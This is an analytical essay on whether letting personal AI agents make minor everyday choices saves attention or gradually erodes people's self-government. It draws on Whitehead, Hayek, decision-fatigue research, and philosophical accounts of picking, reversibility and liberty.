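# Handing many minor decisions to machines: harmless convenience or loss of self-government?

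## What is being handed over, and what the dispute is about

People with an AI assistant on their phone now leave many small daily choices to it. They ask it where to eat and go where it suggests. It rewords an email, and they glance at the new version and send it. It proposes Thursday for a dentist appointment, and they accept. Most of this works well, but someone looking back at the end of the week might be unable to tell the choices she made from those she merely approved.

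Institutions also hand over decisions when they let software rank job applicants or sort their post. People have long disagreed about whether such handovers matter. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead held in 1911 that civilization advances this way, because each choice that no longer needs thought frees attention for one that does. The opposing view is that many small handovers, each of them sensible, wear away people's ability and power to govern themselves, which is what Alexis de Tocqueville feared from an over-helpful state in 1840. This worry now appears in official assessments. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists two systemic risks of general-purpose AI, which are labour market effects and risks to human autonomy. Both sides of the dispute can accept that the machines work properly, follow instructions and choose well.

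The dispute became more pressing in the autumn of 2026, when personal AI agents reached a mass market. These programs answer questions and also act through their users' accounts, opening websites, filling in forms, sending messages and making payments. Meta launched Muse in the US and Canada on 8 September. About six weeks later, more than 10 million people there had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors around a quarter of users turned to it daily. OpenAI introduced its own agents, Dots, to holders of its expensive plans in late September and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. By then ChatGPT, which contains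 Dots, had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to company figures in iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*, though presumably far fewer people run a Dot. In September, Rijo (2026), in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*, reported that 8% of US adults used agentic AI, based on a survey of 7,675 people.

### The terms

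A *decision* is the choice of one option when others were available, as when a hungry person picks the noodle bar over the pizzeria. Approving a suggestion is also a decision, but a narrower one, because the person only chooses whether to accept a single option. Someone who taps yes to the noodle bar may never have thought of the pizzeria. A decision is *minor*, roughly, when the expected loss from choosing badly is too small to justify the time and effort of thinking about it. Choosing a kitchen roll is usually minor in this sense, since few people would gain by spending ten minutes on it.

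*Automation* means using a machine to do a job that a person would otherwise have to do each time. A standing order that pays the rent on the first of the month is automation, and it takes no judgement away from the tenant, who has already set the amount, the payee and the date.

*Offloading* means passing a mental task or choice to a tool to save effort, as people do when they store phone numbers in a handset instead of memorising them. *Delegation* means giving another person or system the task of deciding, while keeping the right to set its terms and take it back. A couple delegate when they ask a florist to choose their wedding flowers for under £400 and without lilies, because they can still raise the budget or go to another florist. Asking a phone where to eat is both offloading and delegation, since it saves effort and passes on a decision. Storing phone numbers is only offloading,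 because the handset has nothing to decide. A manager delegates without offloading when she lets a trainee choose a supplier as practice and spends longer explaining the job than choosing would have taken.

*Disempowerment* is a lasting loss of the ability or the standing to shape what happens in accordance with one's own values. Suppose a man keeps his own accounts until he is thirty, then leaves them to his wife for forty years. If he cannot follow a pension statement when she dies, he has lost an ability. If a court then put his money in the hands of a guardian, he would lose standing as well, because the bank would not take his instructions even if he relearned the arithmetic. Temporary losses, such as those during a week in hospital, do not count. Neither does forgetting how to do long division, for most people, because nothing they care about depends on it. So although nobody disputes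 that people stop practising a skill once a tool takes it over, this does not by itself show that they have lost any power.

*Self-government* is the practice of a person or a people directing their own affairs by their own judgement, as when the residents of a small town meet to debate the school budget and vote on it. A town that has not held such a meeting for ten years has stopped practising self-government, even if it still has the right to.

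### Carrying out a choice and making one

Much of the work people give to agents follows a choice they have already made. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Plus now includes Dots* gives the example of a user who tells the agent which model of television she wants and the most she is willing to pay. The agent watches the price and sends her a link when it drops. People who use an agent to buy gifts leave more of the choice to the software. The Business Times' *Who picked this gift?* (2026) describes shoppers entering a budget and the recipient's age and preferences, from which the software builds a shortlist. Thousands of products would fit that instruction, and the software's ranking determines which few the shopper considers.

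One rough way to tell carrying out a choice from making one is to imagine giving the same instruction to two careful human assistants. If both would have to return the same result, a tool that does their job is carrying out a choice. If they could both follow the instruction and return different results, it left something open, and whoever settles that makes a choice. Tom's Guide also suggests an instruction for flat-hunting: two bedrooms, certain neighbourhoods, a maximum rent, cats allowed, laundry in the unit. That leaves almost nothing open as long as the agent sends every listing that qualifies. If the user asks for the best three instead, the agent has to rank the listings by a standard the user never gave.

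The approval steps in these products come at the moment of sending or paying. Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) says that Muse requires approval before important actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, although Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* found that the default setting prompts for only some actions. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that users of Dots review and approve each purchase an agent makes through ChatGPT's wallet.

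Shoppers seem to want to approve what AI buys for them. In a YouGov poll reported in Coupons in the News' *Shoppers Are Skeptical About Letting AI Do Their Spending And Saving* (2026), 5% of shoppers would let AI complete a purchase after asking them, and 4% would let it buy without asking. People who already shop with AI are more willing to let it buy, but they too want to see the purchase first. The Paypers' *Zeta survey on AI holiday shopping* reports that Zeta, a marketing technology company, asked 2,000 such Americans about holiday gifts. Half would let AI buy if they approved each item, and only 9% would let it buy without that review.

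Yet 76% of the people in Zeta's survey would trust an AI recommendation as much as a friend's, and 43% had bought from a brand they had not known before an AI assistant recommended it. They keep control of payment but are much more willing to let AI influence what they choose. They still have a say in the choice, since 94% cross-check what the AI tells them at least some of the time. These figures are self-reported, and Zeta has a commercial interest in the subject. Retailers, however, are acting as if the choice has moved to AI. The Business Times reports that they are investing in "AI-engine optimisation", which means trying to get their products into an agent's answers.

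Agents can also raise matters that the user had not thought of. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes a Dots tester who had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The agent flagged the omission, prepared the invoice, and sent it once the tester agreed. The tester decided to send the invoice, but the software selected which matter to raise that day, and no approval step covered that selection.

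### The two claims

The *offloading claim* is that handing minor choices to machines leaves people with as much power as before, or more. Power here means the ability and standing to shape what happens in accordance with one's own values, so a survey of how satisfied people feel would not settle the claim. OpenAI and Meta both market their agents with some version of it. OpenAI describes an assistant that takes care of what needs doing "so you can focus on what matters to you", and Meta describes one that relieves its users of tasks "so people can focus on what matters to them". Zuckerberg has gone further and presented the wide distribution of such systems as a way to "put power in people's hands" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Zuckerberg Says Meta's New Muse Wearables Bring 'Personal Superintelligence' Within Reach*, 2026).

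The claim that a person who hands over minor choices keeps as much power over her life as before is easier to defend than the claim that she gains power. The first requires only that those choices contributed little to her power and that she could take them back if she wanted to. The second also requires her to use the attention she saves for something useful. If she saves an hour on the groceries and spends it scrolling through videos, she is as able to run her life as before, but no more so.

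The *erosion claim* is that enough such handovers reduce people's power, even if each one made sense at the time. Researchers have searched 1.5 million conversations with an AI assistant for signs of disempowerment. Because the claim is about the combined effect of many handovers, some common arguments don't address it. Defenders of agents may show that a particular handover was sensible, but that is consistent with the claim. Nor is a bad recommendation evidence for it, since a person who ate a poor dinner can choose for herself tomorrow. The claim would be supported by a person who wants to change how some part of her life is going and finds that she no longer knows how, or that nobody is waiting for her decision.

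The two claims cannot both be true of every small choice, because a person's power cannot both stay intact and shrink. But each can be true of some choices and false of others. Two invented cases, one private and one public, show how.

Ruth is a physiotherapist with two children and a personal AI agent. The agent buys groceries and household goods, keeps the family calendar, and answers routine messages in roughly her own style. It might choose the detergent ten times a year. If it chose badly every time, Ruth would lose a few pounds and her shirts would be a little grey, and she could take the job back at any time without relearning anything. The offloading claim is true of the detergent. People are also most willing to hand over this sort of purchase. In a survey by the shopping-rewards company Wildfire Systems (also covered by Coupons in the News), more than one in five were happy for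 AI to buy groceries or household items without asking, while most wanted to keep control of purchases that involve personal taste, high cost or emotional weight.

Her messages may be another matter. A parent from the school asks whether Ruth can help at the summer fair, and the agent, which has her calendar, politely declines. A colleague suggests lunch, and the agent offers the week after next. Each reply is roughly what Ruth would have written, and a mistake in any one of them would do almost no harm. Suppose that after a year of this the other parents have stopped asking her, and that when the school proposes to merge two classes, she hears about it after they have agreed on a response. She has lost some standing that she cared about, though no single reply caused the loss. If things go that way, the erosion claim is true of the messages. But an agent that answers promptly could instead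 keep up friendships that Ruth would have let lapse. Either way, the harm from one mistake does not separate the detergent from the lunch invitation, because it is close to nothing in both cases. The question is which decisions behave like the detergent and which like the messages, and what feature of a decision someone could use to tell in advance.

The public case is a town council that uses software to handle residents' letters, all of which a clerk used to read. The software files each letter under a heading, forwards those that a department can deal with, and drafts the monthly meeting's agenda from the headings with the most unresolved letters. Councillors may amend the draft. Sending a letter about a broken streetlight to the roads department is as minor a decision as the one about detergent. But suppose twelve tenants of one building write in about damp. The software could correctly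 file their letters under "repairs", among two hundred others, and the repairs team would answer each tenant in turn. If it filed them under the name of the building instead, the building would go before the council. The clerk had to choose headings too, but a councillor could ask the clerk in the corridor what had come in that week. Councillors can still add the damp to the agenda, but only if one of them has already heard about it.

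## The argument that civilization advances by automating choices

Whitehead's remark about civilization comes from the fifth chapter of *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), a book for general readers. The chapter explains why mathematicians use symbols, and its main example is the numerals 0 to 9. Before Europeans adopted them, he wrote, multiplication was difficult, and even dividing one whole number by another took the highest mathematical ability. By 1911 schools were teaching almost everyone in Western Europe to divide numbers of any size, and he thought this would probably have astonished a Greek mathematician more than anything else in the modern world. The notation made this possible without people becoming cleverer, because it turned most of the work into following steps.

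Whitehead then argued that civilization advances by extending "the number of important operations which we can perform without thinking ...". He rejected the advice, common in copybooks and speeches, that people should cultivate the habit of thinking about what they are doing. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges in a battle, which are limited in number, need fresh horses, and "must only be made at decisive moments".

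*A review of Alfred North Whitehead's "Introduction to Mathematics"* (2024) treats Whitehead's sentence as a forecast of automation, and the sentence fits the pocket calculator well. But Whitehead was writing about operations he called important, such as division, and did not mention small choices. Other writers extended his idea to those.

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James advised readers to hand as many details of daily life as they could to habit, which would free their "higher powers of mind" for their proper work. He pitied the man who has to deliberate over when to get up and whether to light each cigar, and who loses half his time to deciding such things or regretting them. But James did not think that every effort saved was a gain. In the same chapter, he recommended doing some small unwelcome thing every day or two to keep the capacity for effort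 in training.

The economist Friedrich Hayek quoted Whitehead in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) to explain what prices do. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal, tin becomes more expensive and manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them know which happened. Hayek thought that much of social life works like this. People follow rules and use symbols whose meaning they do not understand, and so benefit from knowledge that none of them has individually.

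Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, explained in 1971 why attention is worth saving. In passages quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), he compared information to rabbits. Many rabbits soon create a shortage of lettuce, and a lot of information creates a shortage of attention, because information consumes attention. He suggested that his friends work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it.

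Together, these ideas make an argument for the offloading claim. People have limited attention, and small choices use some of it up. Handing those choices to a machine frees that attention, which people then give to more important matters, and so they govern their lives better. Few people would dispute that attention is limited, but the other steps need evidence.

### What small choices cost

Choosing a detergent takes attention, as any activity does. Many people believe that each choice also leaves the chooser in a worse state for the next one. Psychologists call this *decision fatigue*, and it resembles Whitehead's point about fresh horses. If it is real, someone who hands over her small choices saves time and is also in better condition to make the large ones.

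The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. In 2011 Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by boards that handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. The boards sat in three sessions a day, separated by a snack break and a lunch break. According to Glöckner's summary in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016), about 65% of prisoners whose cases came first in a session received a favourable ruling, almost none of those whose cases came last did, and the rate returned to 65% after the break. Danziger and his colleagues cautiously suggested that judges worn down by repeated decisions fall back on the easy option of refusing.

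Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, pointed out that the conclusion depends on the order of cases being unrelated to the timing of meals. They collected 227 further decisions, interviewed lawyers and a parole judge, and concluded that the order was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last, and they were less likely to get parole anyway.

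Glöckner looked at when judges stop for a break. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will tend to put off the cases that end in release. He simulated a judge who makes no errors but manages her time this way, and found a similar steep fall in favourable rulings. The simulation assumes that judges can roughly guess how long the next case will take, which the original researchers doubt. Without that assumption, the simulated drop shrank to roughly 15%.

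The size of the original effect also counts against tiredness as the cause. Psychologists often measure an effect by *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, and conventionally call 0.8 large. Glöckner puts the parole effect at 1.96. Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* argues that no psychological mechanism could produce an effect that large and that psychologists should stop citing the finding.

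Some effect of case order has nevertheless turned up again. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), two of whom co-wrote the original study, collected 804 new rulings from the same setting for *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*. The chance of parole fell from about 60% at the start of a session to around 30% later. They analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately and concluded that legal representation does not explain the pattern. They leave open whether the cause is tiredness, hunger or bad mood.

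Even if judges do tire, the finding gives little support to the argument about small choices. Parole rulings are weighty decisions, and the data may show that judges decide them differently after deciding several others. Nothing in the data suggests that minor choices, such as what to have for lunch, would make a judge's later rulings worse. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, describes how writers on law and AI still cite the study to promote automated decision aids, and objects that the effect is too doubtful to justify them.

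Laboratory experiments on *ego depletion*, the idea that self-control draws on a limited reserve, come closer to the case of small choices because they use small tasks. Participants do one task that requires restraint and then a second one, and researchers check whether they do worse on the second than people whose first task was easy. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recount that their early analysis of the published studies found a medium-sized effect (*d* = 0.62). A later analysis found signs of bias in that literature, and its corrected estimate was close to zero.

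Two large replications followed. In one, 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people and found a *d* of 0.04. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the tiring task was too weak. Participants crossed out the letter *e* according to complicated rules, but their text was easier to read than in the original experiment, and they had not first formed a habit to override, as the original participants had. In the other, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people with one of two procedures and found a *d* of 0.06. The data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one of roughly the size the researchers had specified beforehand.

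Englert and Bertrams (2021) argue in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* that this second project does not settle the matter either. A more exhausting task might show an effect. But the argument for automating small choices depends on an effect from choices as minor as picking a detergent, and the project's researchers saw almost no difference even with tasks chosen to tire people.

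Field studies in health care had seemed to give more support to decision fatigue. Doctors, for example, prescribe antibiotics more often later in the day, but different patients may come later in the day. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, avoided this problem by studying 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where 174 specialist nurses rated how urgently callers needed care. In the early afternoon the morning and afternoon shifts overlap, and nurses on both take calls from the same queue. By then the morning nurses had been at work for six and a half hours on average and had handled about 26 calls, compared with just over half an hour and four calls for the afternoon nurses.

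The researchers had predicted in advance that tired nurses would more often give the rating they usually gave for that kind of complaint, and that they would rate cases as more urgent to be safe. Neither effect appeared, even when the researchers compared calls just before a break with calls just after one. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference. A simple plot of ratings by time of day would have suggested fatigue, since the share of calls rated most urgent rose from 14.8% at around 8 a.m. to 21.1% at midnight.

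The study covers one organisation, whose nurses use software that guides them through symptoms and may steady their judgement. It also did not measure how tired anyone felt. *Decision fatigue experience of front-line nurses* reports interviews with 14 nurses in Jilin province, China, who reported decision fatigue during the COVID-19 epidemic. People can feel worn out by deciding and still decide about as well as before.

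So small choices probably do not use up a reserve that large ones need. They do take time, which is enough to support a more modest version of the argument, but then the saving is only as large as the time the choices took. If Ruth, the physiotherapist with the personal agent, used to spend thirty seconds on each of ten detergent purchases a year, the agent saves her five minutes. If she used to spend half an hour a day on messages, it could save her about 180 hours a year. The messages took longer partly because they needed her judgement about other people, which is also why it is riskier to hand them over.

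### Whether handing over a choice frees attention

When one task no longer needs thought, people can have room to think about another. James repeats the conjuror Robert-Houdin's account of learning, after a month's practice, to read a book while juggling four balls. Tools can have a similar effect. In Storm and Stone's *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (2015), people studied two computer files in turn, and those who saved the first before studying the second remembered more of the second. Runge, Frings and Tempel, in *Saving-Enhanced Performance* (2019), found that saving a list of words also helped people with arithmetic they did straight afterwards.

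These experiments lasted minutes and involved memory, so they are closer to storing numbers in a phone than to asking an agent where to eat. But Storm and Stone also found that the benefit disappeared when people had reason to think saving was unreliable, or when the first file held too little to interfere with the second. The second condition suggests that handing over a choice someone was hardly thinking about will free very little mental capacity.

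Reliability matters more for agents. If Ruth doubts that her agent will answer the school tactfully, she will keep thinking about the school. If she trusts it completely, she gets the full benefit, but she may be the last to notice that its replies are putting people off.

Simon wrote that a computer or a new department reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". An agent may fail that test if it asks its user to approve forty things a day, or if she feels she has to check its work. Nearly all the people in Zeta's survey who shop with AI check its work at least sometimes. Approving and checking are also how a user keeps control of her decisions, so she can often save more attention only by giving up some of that control.

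Simon accepted the consequence and, in a passage that *Information and Attention* quotes, told designers to start from how much information a system will allow to be withheld from others. This is sensible for most information, but it could also lead the town council to miss the tenants' complaints about damp.

### Where the saved time goes

The next step in the argument is that people turn their freed attention to more important matters. Researchers have begun to study, mostly in workplaces, what people do with the time AI saves them.

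Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK, who said on average that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said that it had shrunk. One might expect the backlog to shrink if scientists spent the saved hours testing their best ideas, but its growth may just mean that they are having more ideas. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. The scientists seem to have put their time into something that matters to them, but thinking of more hypotheses than they can test is at best half of the benefit claimed for automating choices. All of these figures are the scientists' own estimates.

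*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result from an experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms, some of whom received an AI tool built into their email and writing software. Those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week and worked less outside normal hours. The experiment detected no change in the amount or mix of tasks they did, which would disappoint an employer who hoped they would move on to harder problems. But the claim that offloading small decisions frees people for weightier matters is about what the workers value, not what their employer values, and a free evening may matter more to them.

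Both studies make it plausible that AI saves some people a useful amount of time. Neither measured whether those people directed their lives more as they wished, which is the argument's ultimate claim. The answer depends partly on whether making the choices they gave up was itself part of directing their lives.

### Rules and values

The main objection to using Whitehead in this way is that his operations follow fixed rules. If two clerks divide 4,182 by 17, both should get 246, and anyone who doubts the answer can multiply back. A person who leaves the sum to a calculator hands over labour without letting anyone else's preferences affect the answer. But an agent that chooses a birthday present has to weigh surprise against usefulness, or a small shop against quick delivery. Its user can see whether she likes the present, but she cannot check the choice as she could check the sum, because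 no rule fixes the right answer.

Whitehead's comparison of thought to cavalry charges shows the same difference. It assumes a general who saves his horses and decides for himself when the decisive moment has come. Someone whose agent sorts her messages and shows her the three that need an answer saves her attention too, but the agent now has a large influence on when she uses it.

Defenders of automation can reply that the things people do without thinking have always involved values. Someone who shakes hands, eats dinner at seven and gives presents at Christmas is acting on values that she mostly adopted from others without weighing them. Hayek made this point about society as a whole when he extended Whitehead's remark to language and to most of what people inherit from earlier generations. Prices also reflect what other people want and can afford, and shoppers respond to them every day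 without judging whether those wants are worthy. Defenders can conclude that acting on unexamined values isn't enough to destroy self-government, since everyone has always done it.

This reply succeeds against the view that self-government requires a person to deliberate over every choice that involves values. It does not show that an agent is like a habit or a price in the ways that matter. A manufacturer who sees that tin has become more expensive still decides whether to pay more, use less or switch to aluminium. Hayek wanted such decisions left to "the man on the spot" and valued prices because they gave that man the information he needed, whereas an agent that does the buying makes the decision in his place.

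Habits also differ from machine decisions in how easily we notice mistakes. James noted that a person barely notices the sensations guiding a habitual action until something goes wrong, when they catch her attention at once. A violinist, for example, feels her bow begin to slip and tightens her grip. Ruth gets no such signal when her software agent turns down an invitation she would have accepted.

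Long acceptance doesn't prove that a habit is harmless, either. James called habit the "enormous fly-wheel of society" and credited it with keeping the miner in his darkness and protecting the rich from the uprisings of the poor. He mostly approved, but a miner who wanted a different life might not have. People can change a custom they dislike, though often slowly, because they can see it and argue about it with others who follow it. A family that has always eaten at seven can agree to eat at eight. Ruth can just as easily tell her agent to accept more invitations, but only if she finds out that it has been declining them.

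## What makes a decision minor

Both defenders and critics of handing minor choices to machines need a way to tell which choices are minor. People use at least four tests, asking whether a choice is worth the effort of thinking about it, whether they care which option they get, whether they could undo the choice, or how much it matters to their lives. Choosing a detergent is minor by all four tests, but choices about pensions, careers and friendships are minor by some and not by others.

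### Whether thinking pays

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2023), in *Second-Order Decisions*, advises people to choose whichever way of deciding has the lowest total cost, counting both the effort of deciding and the mistakes that result. A simple test follows for someone wondering whether to think about a choice or leave it to a machine. Let *p* be the chance that her own thought would improve on the machine's choice, *L* the loss she would avoid if it did, and *c* the cost of thinking. Thinking saves her *p* × *L* on average and costs her *c*, so she should decide for herself only if

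*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a woman's phone suggests a restaurant. She has a one in five chance of finding a better one, which would be worth $5 more to her, and looking would take $2 worth of her time. Her expected gain from looking is 0.2 × $5 = $1, so she should accept the suggestion. Now suppose an app suggests a pension fund. She has only a one in ten chance of finding a better one, but it would leave her $40,000 richer, and reading the documents would take $200 worth of her time. Her expected gain is 0.1 × $40,000 = $4,000, twenty times the value of the time spent.

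She can only guess at such numbers, but a rough guess is good enough for the pension, since looking into the fund would be worthwhile even if she had only one chance in a hundred of improving on it. The restaurant is a closer call, and she should look for herself on an anniversary, when a better meal might be worth more than $10 to her.

If she worked out *p*, *L* and *c* before every dinner, the effort would outweigh the harm of a poor meal. In an earlier paper with the same title, Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (1998) observed that a cost-benefit analysis may take more effort than it is worth, which is one reason people decide in advance how to handle a whole class of choices.

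Sunstein also warns that no single scale measures all these costs. Thinking can take time and cause boredom, anxiety or later regret. Someone who loves reading menus has a negative *c* and should always choose her own restaurant. People sometimes want responsibility for a decision even if somebody else would make it better. Sunstein's example is deciding what to do with the next year of one's life. The formula leaves out that wish unless the person somehow assigns it a value.

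A more serious problem is that *p* depends on the machine. Suppose the pension app improves until the saver has only one chance in 400 of beating it. Her expected gain from thinking falls to $100, which is less than the $200 it would cost her. By the test, choosing a pension fund has become minor, although $40,000 still depends on it. So a choice can fall below the threshold because little is at stake or because the machine is good at it. To find out whether the choice itself is minor, she should compare choosing carefully with choosing carelessly, such as by taking the first fund on the list. Choosing a fund then stays a major decision however good the app becomes, though she may still be wise to trust the app with it.

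### Whether she cares which option she gets

For some choices *L* is zero, because the options are equally good. *Picking and Choosing*, a 1977 paper by the philosophers Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, analyses these cases. People *choose* when they take an option because they prefer it, and *pick* when they take one without having a preference. Ullmann-Margalit's mid-1980s essay *Opting* gives the example of a person who may take one sweet from a bowl of seemingly identical ones.

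This suggests a second definition, in which a decision is minor if the person is indifferent between the options. An agent that picks one of two identical tins of soup for her doesn't override any preference. But Ullmann-Margalit points out that picking isn't necessarily trivial. A patient offered two identical doses of a life-saving drug has to pick one, and her life depends on taking a dose, though not on which one she takes.

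Defining a minor decision as one where the person is indifferent between the options gives different results from the cost test. The woman looking for dinner may slightly prefer noodles to pizza, so dinner isn't minor by this definition, even though her preference is too weak to justify $2 worth of thought. Her pension is a worse problem. Before she has read anything, she may be as indifferent between two funds as between two tins, and the decision would count as minor even though picking blindly could lose her $40,000. To exclude such cases, the definition would have to require that she stay indifferent after learning how the funds differ, which is most of the work she hoped to avoid.

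People often find it hardest to decide between options that are nearly equal, although the choice between them matters least. Someone might spend twenty minutes choosing between two similar phone cases and ten seconds renewing her insurance. *The allocation of time in decision-making* (Chabris, Laibson and colleagues, 2009) describes conditions under which this makes sense. People start with a rough idea of what each option is worth and improve it by thinking. If one option is much better, a rough idea is enough, but if two are close, it takes longer to see which is better. In a study where people made 27 choices between rewards at different times, a model that assumes people allocate their thinking time optimally explained 54% of the variation in the average time each choice took.

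Under the model, the shopper has a reason to spend time finding out whether the phone cases differ. After twenty minutes, though, her difficulty choosing is evidence that they hardly differ, and she could reasonably flip a coin or let an agent choose.

She should not draw the same conclusion from every hard choice. Ullmann-Margalit writes in *Difficult Choices* that these typically involve weighty consequences and a clash of values. One of her examples in *Opting* is a young person talented enough to become either a concert pianist or a mathematician. There are good reasons for each career, but they may not favor one over the other. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) deals with hard cases like this, in which the reasons do not settle the choice.

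The young person has no clear preference, but she is not indifferent either. Philosophers often test for indifference by making one option slightly better. A penny off one of two identical tins is enough to decide which to buy, but an extra $100 a year for pianists would not settle her choice of career. Someone stuck between two options can try this test before handing the choice to a machine. If a small improvement to one option would not settle it, she is not merely picking.

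### Whether she can go back

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and its chief executive at the time, proposed a third way of sorting decisions in his letter to shareholders for 2015. Some decisions are "one-way doors", which are consequential and impossible or nearly impossible to reverse. He wanted people to make these slowly and after wide consultation. Most are "two-way doors", which people can reverse if they dislike the result, and he wanted individuals or small groups with good judgement to make these quickly. He complained that large organisations use the slow process for nearly everything and so experiment too little.

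In a footnote, Bezos called the opposite mistake, rushing irreversible decisions, less interesting, and wrote that companies that make it habitually go extinct before they get large. That may be a reason for a large company to worry more about slowness, but it doesn't help a person or a town, which has to live with the result of a rushed decision.

Whether a decision can be undone doesn't settle how much harm it can do. Nobody can undo eating a dinner, but its effects are usually over by bedtime. The saver can probably switch pension funds in an afternoon, yet a bad fund could cost her $40,000. Amazon's letter for 2024 describes two-way doors, or reversible decisions, as having few if any consequences when someone gets them wrong. This is true only if the person notices the mistake and acts on it. If the $40,000 loss built up evenly over forty years, a saver who checked and switched after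 one year would lose $1,000, while one who never checked would lose the full amount.

A person may be unable to undo a series of decisions even when she can undo each one. Ullmann-Margalit called one form of this *drifting* in *Opting* and a later version of the essay, *Big Decisions: Opting, Converting, Drifting* (2006). A drifting person knows that she is making decisions, but does not realise that any of them is big. She can see only in retrospect that together they determined the shape of her life. Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who described how people can commit themselves little by little until they are bound to a spouse or a profession they never decided on.

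Suppose a lecturer accepts a term's teaching abroad, extends it to a year, and then stays two more. After the first term she can return to her old job and her flat. After a year her children have settled into school there. After three years her university has given her old post to someone else, and her husband has found work he enjoys. She could have refused each extension when it was offered, but refusing another now would not restore the job and the life she left.

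Yet Ullmann-Margalit recommends almost the same steps to someone offered a professorship in an unfamiliar country, who might teach there for a term, then bring the family for a year, and only then decide. Sunstein favours small, reversible steps when people lack reliable information and fear bad surprises. The Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* describes a similar strategy called testing the waters. Unlike someone who drifts, a person testing the waters knows which large decision she is approaching and intends to make it.

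A person who uses an agent could drift even further. Ullmann-Margalit's drifter makes each small decision herself, and might at some point stop and consider what they add up to. A user whose agent renews subscriptions, reschedules meetings and answers invitations may not know that it made these decisions.

Asking someone later whether she wants to go back won't always reveal that a large change has happened. A note in *Big Decisions* describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring once they were parents. He had a child, became boring, and was happy. His earlier self disapproved of the man he would become and his later self approved, so it is unclear whose opinion should decide whether he chose well. The same problem arises when someone's taste and habits change over years of following an agent's suggestions. If she is content, that counts against calling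 the changes a loss, but it doesn't show that they were small.

### How much it matters

On the fourth definition, a decision is minor if it has little bearing on what a person cares about most. In his influential 1979 essay *What's wrong with negative liberty*, the philosopher Charles Taylor argued that people judge a restriction on freedom by the importance of the purposes it obstructs. Negative liberty is freedom from interference by others. Taylor compared Britain with Albania, whose communist government had banned religion. Britain had many more traffic lights, and a driver in London might have to stop at several a day, whereas a ban on public worship would affect many believers only once a week. If freedom depended on how few acts a government restricts, Albania could count as the freer country, which Taylor thought absurd.

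Doyle, in *A Defense Against Attacks on Negative Liberty* (2020), replies that Taylor miscounted, because religion covers many separate freedoms. A country that made everyone live as the Amish do would restrict their transport, clothing, education and work at every hour of the day. Doyle also imagines a traffic light that people must obey before every step, and that might stay red for a day. Most people would give up a great deal to be rid of it, perhaps even their freedom of religion.

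The political philosopher Ian Carter defends a more systematic way of counting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains, he counts the combinations of acts open to a person instead of single acts. Suppose a believer has ten occasions in a week to pray or not. Her week could go in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and a fully enforced ban on prayer leaves only one. If a driver has ten occasions to cross a junction or not, and a red light stops her on one, she still has 512 of her 1,024 combinations. The believer's loss is the same even if she would have prayed only once, because the count includes what she could have done.

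This answers Taylor's example, but simple counting still treats some very different restrictions alike. A ban on humming at noon on Tuesday would also halve the number of ways a week could go, as would a ban on voting in that day's election. To distinguish the two bans, the count has to include what each act makes possible later, such as a change of government. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists further problems that anyone measuring freedom must solve, including how to divide up a person's options and whether to give some more weight.

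Judging by significance has its own problem, because someone has to decide what is significant. Doyle objects that Taylor allows people to be wrong about their own deepest purposes, so an outside standard ultimately determines what freedom requires of them. The example of the drifting lecturer shows that people do misjudge how much a decision matters. But she can correct herself later by her own standards, without needing anyone else to tell her what she should have valued.

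Taylor's and Carter's arguments both bear on claims such as "ninety per cent of my decisions are automated". The figure depends first on what counts as one decision. Suppose a man makes ten decisions a week himself and leaves a grocery order of forty items to an agent. The agent makes 9% of the total if the order counts as one decision, and 80% if each item does.

Even if people agreed on how to count decisions, the percentage would not show which ones he had kept. One man might automate his groceries, routes and music but decide for himself where to work and whom to see. Another might choose his own groceries but let an agent decide which of his friends hear from him. Both could truthfully report ninety per cent, so Taylor's objection applies.

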